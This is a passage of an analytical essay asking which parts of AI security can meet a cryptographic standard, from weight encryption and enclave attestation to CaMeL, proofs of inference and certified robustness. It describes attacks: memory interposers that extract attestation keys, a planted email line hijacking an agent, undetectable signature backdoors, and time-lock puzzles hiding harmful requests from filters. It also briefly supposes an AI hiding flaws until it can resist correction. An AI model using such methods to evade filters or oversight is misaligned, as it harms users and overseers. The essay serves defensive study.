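elspood makes the same distinction with the retailer TJX, which suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines. Its share price soon recovered. No such recovery would follow if an AI system killed everyone.

This is a good answer if the first serious failure of an AI system is likely to be irreversible, but a weaker one if smaller failures come first and people learn from them. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* gives some reason to expect that, since it predicts that AI will develop and spread unevenly, with no single moment when it overtakes people. But small failures are useful warnings only if they have the same causes as the large ones. An AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would give its developers few earlier failures to learn from.

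Caution also has drawbacks. The critic in the Arbital comments, who was also working on ways to control AI, worried less about rare flaws than about methods that would make AI systems a hundred times as expensive to run, because developers would probably not use such methods. He suggested that early cryptographers would have done well to find workable ideas first and apply the strictest standards to them later.

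### Whole system or small core?

If a failure could be catastrophic, a standard like the cryptographer's would be very valuable, but that doesn't make it practical or even possible to meet. However great the danger, it doesn't make an AI system small, exactly specified or easy to strengthen, as AES is.

One commenter on the second dialogue argued that an AI has no separate "friendly part", just as an operating system has no separate "secure part". On this view, alignment depends on how the whole system behaves in every situation it meets, and Dai's point about goals suggests that it also depends on the people the system serves. If so, a cipher is the wrong model for AI. Developers could still look for failures and remove assumptions, but they would face the same difficulties in reaching near-absolute assurance as they would with a hospital's network.

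Another commenter was more hopeful and cited Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments. Roughly speaking, only the small program that keeps the compartments apart has to be correct. Others replied that Qubes can't protect data from a flaw in the application that handles it, which is also a limit of seL4.

An AI system might have a small core in a component around the model, such as the code that controls which actions the model may take, or in a property of the model itself. One such property is corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. According to his defender, Yudkowsky thought one of the likelier paths to an unexpectedly easy solution was for researchers to find a good enough version of corrigibility that was easy to train. Either kind of core could support a cipher-like standard only if people specified it precisely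 enough for outsiders to recognise a violation. Similarly, elspood agreed that programs might one day check AI systems for alignment, but only if somebody first defined the desired qualities formally.

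## Which parts around an AI model resemble a primitive?

An AI company surrounds its models with software and hardware that store them, run them and carry out their requests. Some of these components do jobs so narrow that engineers might specify them almost as exactly as a cipher. A cipher can meet a near-absolute standard because its specification is small and fixed, many people share it, extra strength takes little computation, outsiders can verify a claimed break, and users rarely have to change it. The components around a model meet these five conditions to very different degrees.

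### Encrypting and signing the weights

Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's permission. Ciphers can easily protect the file. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at four bits each, is 200 gigabytes. At the best-case speeds worked out earlier for one processor core, AES-128 would encrypt it in 42 seconds and AES-256 in 59. A server can load a model once and run it for weeks, so the extra 17 seconds hardly matter.

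Signing adds even less. The developer hashes the file and signs the hash, so customers can tell whether anybody has altered the weights. A developer can use SLH-DSA, the more conservative of NIST's two new standards, with almost no overhead, because a 29,792-byte signature adds less than a millionth to the size of a 200-gigabyte file. The signature identifies the model but doesn't show that the model is safe.

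A server has to decrypt the weights before using them, and it needs the key to do so, because the existing methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a report for RAND, a US research organisation, on how attackers might steal a model's weights. It covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, one co-author's company. AES protects against a thief who copies the encrypted file from a disk or a network, but not against one who steals the key or takes over a server that has already decrypted the weights.

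The RAND report grades defences on five levels, according to the attacker they can resist. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops crime syndicates or disloyal employees, and level 5 is for a company that a nation state has made its priority target. A company could use the same AES-256 encryption at every level. To move up, it has to change who can reach the weights and on which machines. The speaker says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, but expects them to move the weights into data centres.

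Using a longer encryption key takes almost no effort, but tighter control of the people and machines that can access a company's weights slows down research every day. Outsiders also can't check how well these controls work, because a thief who has copied the weights will probably keep quiet, and the company may not notice the theft.

Weights are at least a single file. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), covers the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. These are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. Encryption helps much less here because nobody can say exactly what to encrypt.

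### Confidential computing and attestation

RAND's proposals for protecting decrypted weights include confidential computing. SecurityWeek explains that a computer using this technique works on decrypted data only inside a heavily protected part of its hardware. Engineers call this part a trusted execution environment or secure enclave. The processor encrypts whatever it sends from there to the memory chips, so even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read it.

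The owner of the weights also needs to know that a distant machine really has this protection. Attestation is meant to tell her, roughly as follows:

1. The processor hashes the software that it loads into the protected area.

2. It signs the hash with a secret attestation key, which the chip's manufacturer has certified.

3. The owner checks the signature and compares the hash with that of software she has approved.

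4. If both are correct, she sends the key to the weights through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

A valid signature shows only that somebody with a certified key signed this hash. The owner still has to assume that such keys never leave their chips and that the approved software has no flaw that would let an attacker in.

In the autumn of 2025, researchers showed how to extract the keys by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory and its motherboard. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of the boards used in two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000. WireTap only records memory traffic. The processor encrypted the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, a weakness similar to that of ECB mode, so the researchers could compile a dictionary of ciphertexts and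 their meanings. Battering RAM interferes with the memory's addresses instead, and Intel acknowledged that it lets an attacker read and write protected memory at will.

Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, but a third, TEE.fail, worked on the DDR5 memory in current servers. Its developers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), took attestation keys from Intel machines that were "fully updated" and had "trusted status". With such keys, an attacker can also defeat the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips and run AI workloads without any of the promised protection. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes, although the attacker must both open the machine and control the operating system's kernel.

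The attackers did not have to break AES or a signature scheme. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and Keysight notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded them. A cipher's threat model assumes an attacker with generous capabilities, but the threat model for these chips excludes attacks that a real attacker can carry out with equipment costing less than $1,000.

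How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. A developer that keeps its own servers in a guarded building and mainly fears hackers abroad can ignore interposers with little added risk. But if a government uses attestation to check which models a developer is running, the possible attacker is the developer, which owns the machines and can open as many as it likes in private. If it extracts one key, it may be able to sign false statements until the manufacturer finds out and revokes the key.

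Chip designers could make the memory encryption stronger, but it would take more memory and time. They could store an eight-byte counter with every 64-byte block of memory, so that the same data would encrypt differently each time it was written, and an eight-byte tag to detect tampering. The counters and tags would need a quarter as much memory as the data, and the processor would have to fetch and check them. Even then, someone might extract the key directly from the processor.

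Outsiders can check a claimed break fairly well. TEE.fail published the plans for its interposer, according to SecurityWeek, so anybody with a suitable server can try to repeat the attack. The results may not apply for long, because manufacturers release new processors and memory every few years. Years of failed attacks on DDR4 servers would have been only partial evidence that DDR5 servers were secure.

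### Isolation

Developers often let a model write and run programs, and they need to isolate those programs from everything else. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had reached outside systems. One common barrier is a hypervisor, the program that divides a computer into virtual machines and keeps them apart.

Amazon Web Services has proved part of its hypervisor correct. The whole hypervisor was poorly suited to proof because it also contained device drivers and business logic. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the company moved the code that enforces isolation into a small component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it must go through the engine for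 any operation that touches a customer's data, and the engine checks every request.

The specification states what the engine must do in each case it covers. For example, if the engine receives a request to switch on a virtual processor that is already running, it must return the error "AlreadyOn" and change nothing else. Amazon's engineers proved that the code follows such rules, always finishes and never reads or writes memory improperly.

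A separate proof covers secrecy. If two copies of a computer differ only in a private number, an observer who sees only the public numbers can't tell them apart. If an operation then makes the copies look different to him, he has learned something about the private number. The proof shows that the operations it covers never make the copies look different to him, except where the specification allows information out.

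The program Isabelle/HOL has checked the steps of this proof, as it did for seL4's. Amazon's proof had about 260,000 lines when Mulligan (2025) announced it in *Nitro Isolation Engine* in December 2025, and 330,000 by the time the machines went on general sale. seL4's original proof had about a quarter of a million lines for 8,700 lines of code, or about 29 lines of proof per line of code. If Amazon's proof has a similar ratio, it covers roughly 11,000 lines of code. That is only a guess, since the two teams used different programming languages and methods, but it suggests that a verified core for a commercial cloud can be about as small as a research microkernel.

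The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan wrote that the engine behaved as specified "for all operations", but Saidi later wrote more narrowly, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, that the proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. He also says the proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proof, say the management of PCI devices is still to come. This gap matters for AI because the chips that run large models usually connect to a server as PCI devices. For now, the proof is more relevant to the ordinary machines where an agent runs its programs than to those that run the model.

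Amazon can extend the proof to more operations, but this takes a lot of work. Amazon needed 70,000 more lines of proof in the months after the announcement. Many customers benefit from that work, though, because the engine is always on in servers with Amazon's newest processor, and those who rent the servers don't have to do anything to get it.

Outsiders could check the proof easily if they had it. Isabelle is free, and Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that the quarter-million-line version ran in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Amazon has published its general proof tools, and Saidi says the company plans to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs. They would then have to judge whether the specification requires the right properties, which takes much longer than running the proof.

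Like seL4, the engine can't stop a program from misusing access it has been given, so an agent allowed to send email can still send a secret to a stranger.

### A permission layer between the model and its tools

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design for controlling what an agent does with the tools it is allowed to use. A prompt injection is text planted in an email, web page or file to trick an agent into treating it as an instruction. Developers can train a model to ignore such text, but attackers keep looking for wording that works.

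CaMeL instead uses two models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains the main parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of Monday's meeting to the address in Ana's latest message.

1. The "privileged" model sees only the user's request, not Ana's message or the minutes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to find the message, extract the address, fetch the minutes and send them.

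2. The interpreter runs this program and calls the tools, such as the one that searches the user's mail.

3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter passes Ana's message to the "quarantined" model. This model can read untrusted text but can't use any tools.

4. The interpreter stores the address it gets back, with labels called capabilities. They record where the address came from and who may read it. The minutes have labels too.

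5. Before sending the email, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might say that minutes can go only to people who attended the meeting.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to Ana's message telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements. The privileged model never receives that line, and the program has no step that fetches bank statements. The quarantined model may be fooled by the line, but it can't carry out the instruction.

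A more effective attack is to plant the attacker's own address, which the quarantined model might return instead of Ana's. The program then follows the same steps but uses the attacker's address. Simon Willison's earlier design, the Dual LLM pattern, separated the two models but had no defence against this. CaMeL's interpreter checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the minutes, and blocks the message because the attacker isn't.

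AgentDojo is a public set of tasks for testing agents against prompt injections. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks, and agents with the defence perform about as well on the tasks as agents without it. CaMeL does make agents somewhat less useful, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

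CaMeL's guarantee depends much less on how the models behave than a defense based on training does. Even if the quarantined model treats every false statement it reads as true, it can't add a step to the program, and the interpreter still checks the values it returns. But the guarantee assumes that the interpreter works correctly and that somebody has written the right policy.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) questions whether the interpreter is a good basis for strong guarantees. Even the restricted form of Python has features that make it hard to predict where data will go, such as variables that change type while a program runs. The paper recommends a purpose-built language whose rules for data can be checked before the program starts. CaMeLoT likewise adds formal logic so that plans can be verified in advance.

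Even with a better language, someone would still have to write the policy. In the example, the user may want the minutes to go to a colleague who missed the meeting. A strict policy blocks that email, while a loose one might let the attacker's through. The interpreter could ask the user for approval each time, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them. The bank's help desk also has to choose between strict and loose rules when a customer asks it to reset a password.

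CaMeL also can't check whether permitted text is true. If the user wants a summary of a product review, a planted sentence can make the summary falsely favourable without violating any rule about where data may go. And CaMeL depends on the privileged model following the user's wishes. If that model had aims of its own, it could write a harmful program, and the interpreter would stop only the steps that the policy forbids.

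Extra strength therefore takes little computation but makes the system less useful, because every stricter rule blocks some legitimate work. At least when the policy is explicit, outsiders can use the record of a run to confirm that planted text caused a forbidden tool call. The interpreter is therefore a promising candidate for public attempts to break it, and perhaps for formal proof, provided that developers settle on one design.

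### Proofs that a stated model produced an output

A customer who pays for a large model can't easily tell whether the company used a smaller one to save money. In principle, the company can address this with a cryptographic proof. It first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model produces that answer from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the computation.

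Most of a language model's computation is adding up products of numbers, and many proof systems check such sums with the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the company claims that 3, 1, 4 and 2 add up to 10. Both sides describe the numbers with the formula h(a, b) = 3 + a − 2b, where a and b are each 0 or 1.

1. The company leaves a open, adds up the formula for both values of b, and sends the result, q₁(z) = 4 + 2z. The customer checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 4 + 6 = 10.

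2. The customer picks a random number, say 5, and calculates q₁(5) = 14. The company must now show that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) = 14.

3. The company sends q₂(z) = 8 − 2z, which is the formula with a set to 5. The customer checks that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = 8 + 6 = 14.

4. The customer picks another random number, say 7, and calculates q₂(7) = −6. One check remains, that h(5, 7) = 3 + 5 − 14 = −6.

For a billion numbers, the customer would need about 30 rounds instead of a billion additions. In a real system, the last value comes with evidence that it matches the commitment, so the customer doesn't need the formula itself.

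If the company had claimed that the total was 11, it would have had to send a false line in step 1 to pass the customer's check. Two different lines meet at most at one point, so unless the customer chose that point, the company would have had to defend another false claim in the next round. Sable, a recent system, draws these random numbers from a set of about 2^124. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) calculates an error of 2^−103 for the interactive proof, under standard assumptions about its hash function. So the strength of such a proof can be stated in bits, like a cipher's.

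Once a proof exists, strengthening it also takes fairly little extra work. Running an interactive proof a second time with new random numbers roughly squares the chance of getting away with a false claim, for at most twice the work. But the first proof takes a lot of work. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) puts general-purpose proofs at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the work of running the program itself. Systems designed for AI do better. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) measured one called zkGPT on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The model took 94.55 milliseconds to process 64 tokens, and the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long.

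Sable reduces the ratio to between 41 and 50 for models of about 30 billion weights. On one graphics processor, it proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, in 92.5 seconds. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. He calculates the ratio against his own software for running the model, so it would be higher against faster commercial software.

The table gives the time per token for five systems. The figures for zkGPT, zkLLM and Attestable come from a comparison in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which warns that results on different hardware and at different security levels aren't directly comparable. The figure for Anthropic's FlashProve comes from Solberg, who built a competing system.

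| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Server without a graphics processor | 0.68 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One A100 | 0.39 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 0.019 seconds (company's claim) |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 0.009 seconds |

FlashProve's figure counts every token a proof processes, but under the default setting a proof processes 1,024 tokens and checks only the one that comes next. That works out to about nine seconds of computing per checked token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but with a looser test.

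In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated such proofs "Requires R&D" for the largest models, because they were orders of magnitude too expensive to sell. Solberg's results two months later make them look practical for audits of mid-sized models, though not for every answer. Suppose an auditor demands proofs for a random one in 1,000 answers, chosen after the company has committed to all of them. If each proof costs 50 times as much as running the model, this adds about 5 per cent to the company's computing bill. If the company used the wrong model for 1 per cent of a million answers, its chance of escaping detection would be 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. If it cheated on only one important answer, however, it would escape detection 999 times out of 1,000.

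A much faster method checks only part of each computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to all the intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along one path through the network. zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove the same model in full. Checking one path gives much weaker assurance, so this is another case where the full standard can be met but takes far longer.

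Exactness also requires changing the model. Ordinary AI software rounds numbers differently on different machines, so it has no single correct output to prove. Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. On one standard set of texts, this version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. The company has to serve the whole-number version to its customers, because the proof does not cover the original.

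Sable's proofs are also large, at 106 to 477 mebibytes, and each one leaks a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so he recommends the system only for open models. FlashProve hides the weights and needs only about 18.8 megabytes per request.

Outsiders can confirm a break by running the public checking program on a forged proof and recomputing the answer to show that the statement is false, but they have had little time to look for one. These systems are easy to get subtly wrong. Sable, for instance, does arithmetic modulo a prime of about two billion, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. If the prime were 7, 3 × 5 would leave a remainder of 1, so a careless system would accept 1 as the product. Solberg proves that no calculation in Sable can wrap around like this. Anthropic had a computer check the mathematical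 proof of FlashProve's protocol, but only tested the program that implements it. Many experts' designs have failed in NIST's competitions, so a few more years of public attacks would be better evidence than these proofs and tests.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the company ran the model it committed to. If the model gives dangerous advice, the company can still prove that the advice came from that model.

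### Verdicts

The ratings below apply to each component separately. A company that relies on several components also has to connect them securely, for example by making sure that a server can't obtain the key to the weights without passing attestation.

| Component | Small, fixed specification? | Shared by many? | Is extra strength cheap? | Can outsiders check a break? | Seldom changes? | Verdict |
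|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and signatures for weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Primitives |
| Keys, staff and servers that handle decrypted weights | No | No | No | Rarely | No | A system |
| Hardware attestation | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, with physical access to a server | No | A system that contains primitives |
| Amazon's isolation engine | Yes, for the operations proved so far | Yes | No, each new operation needs more proof | Only with access to the code and proofs | Partly | Close to a primitive, if the hardware works as assumed |
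| CaMeL's interpreter | Nearly | Not yet | No, stricter checks can block useful work | Yes | Not yet | Could come close to a primitive |
| CaMeL's policies | No | No | No, stricter rules block useful work | Only if the policy is explicit | No | Part of a system |
| Proofs of inference | Yes, for a given model | Not yet | Yes, but the first proof is expensive | Yes | Not yet | Like a primitive, but new and expensive |

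## Can a trained model itself be held to such a standard?

A proof of inference shows which model produced an answer, and an interpreter such as CaMeL's limits what a model can do with its tools, but neither shows whether the model behaves well. Nobody wrote down the model's behaviour in advance. Training adjusts billions of weights until the outputs score highly, and an engineer can read every weight without knowing how the model will answer a new request.

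### What would count as a break?

The main claim for AES-128 is that nobody can find a randomly chosen key in much less than 2^128 operations. Outsiders can check any report of a faster attack.

The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is the claim that it never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, identify several obstacles to stating this claim formally. One is that harm depends on facts outside the conversation. The address of a women's refuge protects a woman fleeing her husband, but endangers her if the chatbot gives it to him. The answer is the same text in both cases, so no rule about the text alone can distinguish them. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

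A developer could claim instead that its model never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from the weights. Or the developer could forbid something easier to measure, such as answers on a list of topics. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may match people's judgements of harm in ordinary use but stop matching them once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

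A researcher and a developer can disagree about whether a model has been broken, because they have no specification to check the claim against, as they would for a cipher. Suppose the researcher gets a model to explain how to pick a lock and reports this as a break. The developer can reply that library books explain it too.

Tests can at least estimate how often a model does something that everyone agrees is bad. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. The evidence is not strong, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37 per cent chance of doing the same. Over three million miles, the chance would fall to 5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, showing that a model fails less than once in 2^128 requests would take about 10^39 tests.

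The estimate also holds only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. An attacker looks for the inputs that the testers missed, which was Yudkowsky's point about searches and rare flaws. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, and users got around its precautions within a day.

### A guarantee against small changes

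Researchers have obtained something closer to a cipher's guarantee for a much narrower property, an image classifier's resistance to small changes in a picture. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) notes that training the classifier on altered pictures, a common defence, comes without a guarantee and can fail against attacks adapted to it.

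Randomized smoothing does come with a guarantee. The method took its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), and works like this:

1. The computer makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to each one. Every brightness value changes by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

2. An ordinary classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.

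3. From the votes, the computer calculates p, a cautious estimate of the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label.

4. It then calculates a radius, R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. No alteration smaller than 1.16 can change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the brightness values.

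The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and altering the picture moves the cloud. In the worst case for the defender, all the copies with a different label lie beyond a straight boundary, and the attacker moves the cloud directly towards it. If 99 per cent of the cloud is on the near side, the cloud's centre is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. The attacker has to move the cloud that far before half the copies get a different label.

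This guarantee covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. In one respect it is better than the evidence for AES, because it rests on a proof instead of a record of failed attacks. The main remaining uncertainty comes from estimating p from a limited number of copies.

But the alterations the guarantee covers are tiny. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. If they run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads an alteration of size 1.16 evenly over all of them, each value changes by 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. Turning one black pixel white is an alteration of size √3, or about 1.73, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

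The main alternative to smoothing is to build a network whose outputs can't change quickly as the input changes. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names these "Lipschitz" networks and smoothing as the two best approaches for alterations measured in this way. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the radius for a Lipschitz network as M/(L√2), where M is the gap between the two highest scores and L limits how fast the scores can change. If L is 1 and the gap is 0.2, the radius is about 0.14. This approach needs no random copies. However, if the network is trained without regard to the gap, its radii may be correct but close to zero.

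Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with at least a given radius. Lipschitz networks have long done badly on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports networks with about a billion weights that beat earlier work on ImageNet by 8 per cent at a radius of 1 and by 3 per cent at a radius of 0.14. A radius of 1 covers changing one colour in one pixel from nothing to full brightness. The method needed a separately trained network for each radius.

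### What extra robustness costs

Adding 128 bits to a cipher's key takes 40 per cent more computation. Smoothing gains much less from extra computation. According to Lin and colleagues, the classifier usually has to process 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. The table shows the largest radius that smoothing can guarantee when σ is 0.5, the user wants 99.9 per cent confidence, and every copy gets the same label.

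| Noisy copies | Highest p the votes can support | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 takes ten times as much computation but increases the radius by only about a fifth, and the next tenfold increase adds less. A larger σ also increases the radius without extra copies, but the heavier noise hides more of the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes. To get useful radii, developers usually have to train the classifier on noisy pictures, which takes more computation and can reduce its accuracy on clean ones.

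Lin and colleagues' method runs the network only once, then samples from an approximation of its outputs, which is much faster. They report certifying pictures up to 494 times as fast on small devices. Their calculation treats the network as nearly linear around each picture, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is, although they offer a theoretical argument that the guarantee remains valid.

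For language models, developers often rely on safety classifiers, which screen requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. In theory, developers could strengthen this screening with as little extra work as it takes to strengthen a cipher. If 20 independent classifiers each miss one harmful request in 100, only one in 10^40 gets past them all, a smaller chance than that of guessing a 128-bit key at the first attempt. If each also blocks 1 per cent of innocent requests, the 20 together block only about 18 per cent.

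Layered classifiers learn from similar examples, so they share weaknesses, as other layered defences do, and an attacker can keep rewriting a request until it gets past all of them. A developer can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which gives it more chances to notice a trick. But extra reasoning provides no guaranteed robustness radius or security level in bits, so people have to judge its value from the attacks they have tried.

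### Why a bound on changes is not a bound on harm

Even a large radius would be little evidence that a chatbot is safe. The guarantee covers altered versions of an original input, but someone attacking a chatbot usually writes the whole request, so there is no original.

The guarantee preserves bad answers as well as good ones. If a model gives dangerous advice in reply to one request, a large radius means it will give the same advice in reply to every similar request.

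Sometimes a small change to the input should change the answer. The questions "Which mushrooms are edible?" and "Which mushrooms are inedible?" differ by two letters, and a model that gave the same list for both would be stable, but its answer could kill someone. A developer would need to know which changes should matter, which again requires the missing definition of harm.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

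Cryptography can help the attacker too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plans to secretly sell applicants instructions for changing a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the bank approves the loan.

The simpler of two methods uses a signature scheme, roughly as follows:

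1. The company generates a pair of keys and keeps the signing key.

2. It builds into the classifier a check for whether some of the digits in an application form a valid signature.

3. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it answers as an honest classifier would.

A bank that can only submit applications and see the answers would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two classifiers differ. This argument assumes only that the signature scheme is secure. But an expert who could read the classifier's code might notice the signature check.

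The other method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training algorithm exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting classifier from one trained without tampering. Their proof covers a simple learning method called random Fourier features. A similar proof, which relies on a different assumption, covers networks with a single hidden layer. Neither covers the much deeper networks in today's language models.

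These results limit what anybody can certify by inspecting a finished classifier. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that resist all small changes to their inputs. If a backdoor of this kind exists for the method, a dishonest supplier can deliver a classifier that looks just as robust but that he can fool by slightly changing any input. Smoothing avoids this problem by building a new classifier that averages the original's outputs over noisy copies of each input. The average is stable whatever the original contains. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence of this kind, but warn that the defender must know roughly how large the attacker's changes will be.

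*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the danger is more limited when an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model learns the attacker's secret trigger rule from, say, 1,000 labelled examples, a defender who has 1,000 such examples and knows the training procedure can repeat the training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model.

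Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when learning the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem. But the defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, and a careful attacker can make them rare. The result also doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier or employee who can change the weights or the random numbers directly.

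### Filters that are too slow

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show a limit on safety classifiers, which it calls filters. Its main result depends on time-lock puzzles, which take a long time to solve even though they can be made quickly.

The best-known puzzle starts with the number 2 and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by some number N. If N is 77 and there are ten squarings, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because he knows that 77 is 7 × 11. He calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, finds that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets the answer from 2^4 = 16. For a puzzle with a billion squarings and an N hundreds of digits long, the solver needs a billion steps, one after another, while the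 maker needs a few thousand.

Ball and colleagues describe an attacker who puts a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. They construct a model that recovers the puzzle, solves it and obeys the request. Assuming time-lock puzzles exist, no filter can tell these prompts from ordinary ones if it runs much faster than the model. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no efficient filter can tell them apart, even with more time than the model. The proof of this second result needs only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist.

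The attacker can make the puzzle almost instantly, while the defender has to run a filter for about as long as the model itself runs. With a cipher, the attacker has to do far more work than the defender. A company might accept the extra computation for a few sensitive uses, but it would then need a reason to trust the filter more than the model.

Filtering the answers instead of the prompts doesn't always help. In another construction, no efficient filter can distinguish a model's harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. This construction assumes that the filter has no direct way to measure harm. Ball and colleagues have in mind answers such as a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

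Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their main proof are contrived. The theorems show that filters can't protect every possible model, which is much weaker than showing that they fail on the models companies actually train. The researchers argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. They cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts, which exploited a flaw that people had treated as a theoretical curiosity. The results still rule out a general guarantee for filters that ignore how the model works. A developer who wants to show that its own model is not one of the bad cases has to examine the model or its training, and the backdoor results limit what examining the weights can establish.

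### Moving the proof outside the model

Dalrymple and colleagues want to avoid proving anything about the weights. In what they call guaranteed safe AI, a developer can treat the model as untrusted and check its proposals before they take effect. The check has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how an action affects the world, and how uncertain that description is.

- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.

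- A verifier produces a proof, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure, that people can audit.

Suppose an AI system proposes settings for a power grid every few minutes. The world model consists of equations for how current flows through the lines, and a range of possible demand. The specification might require the chance of overloading any line to stay below one in a million. The verifier checks each proposal and rejects any that it can't confirm meets the specification. The check doesn't depend on how the system arrived at its proposal, so it works even if no one understands the system's weights.

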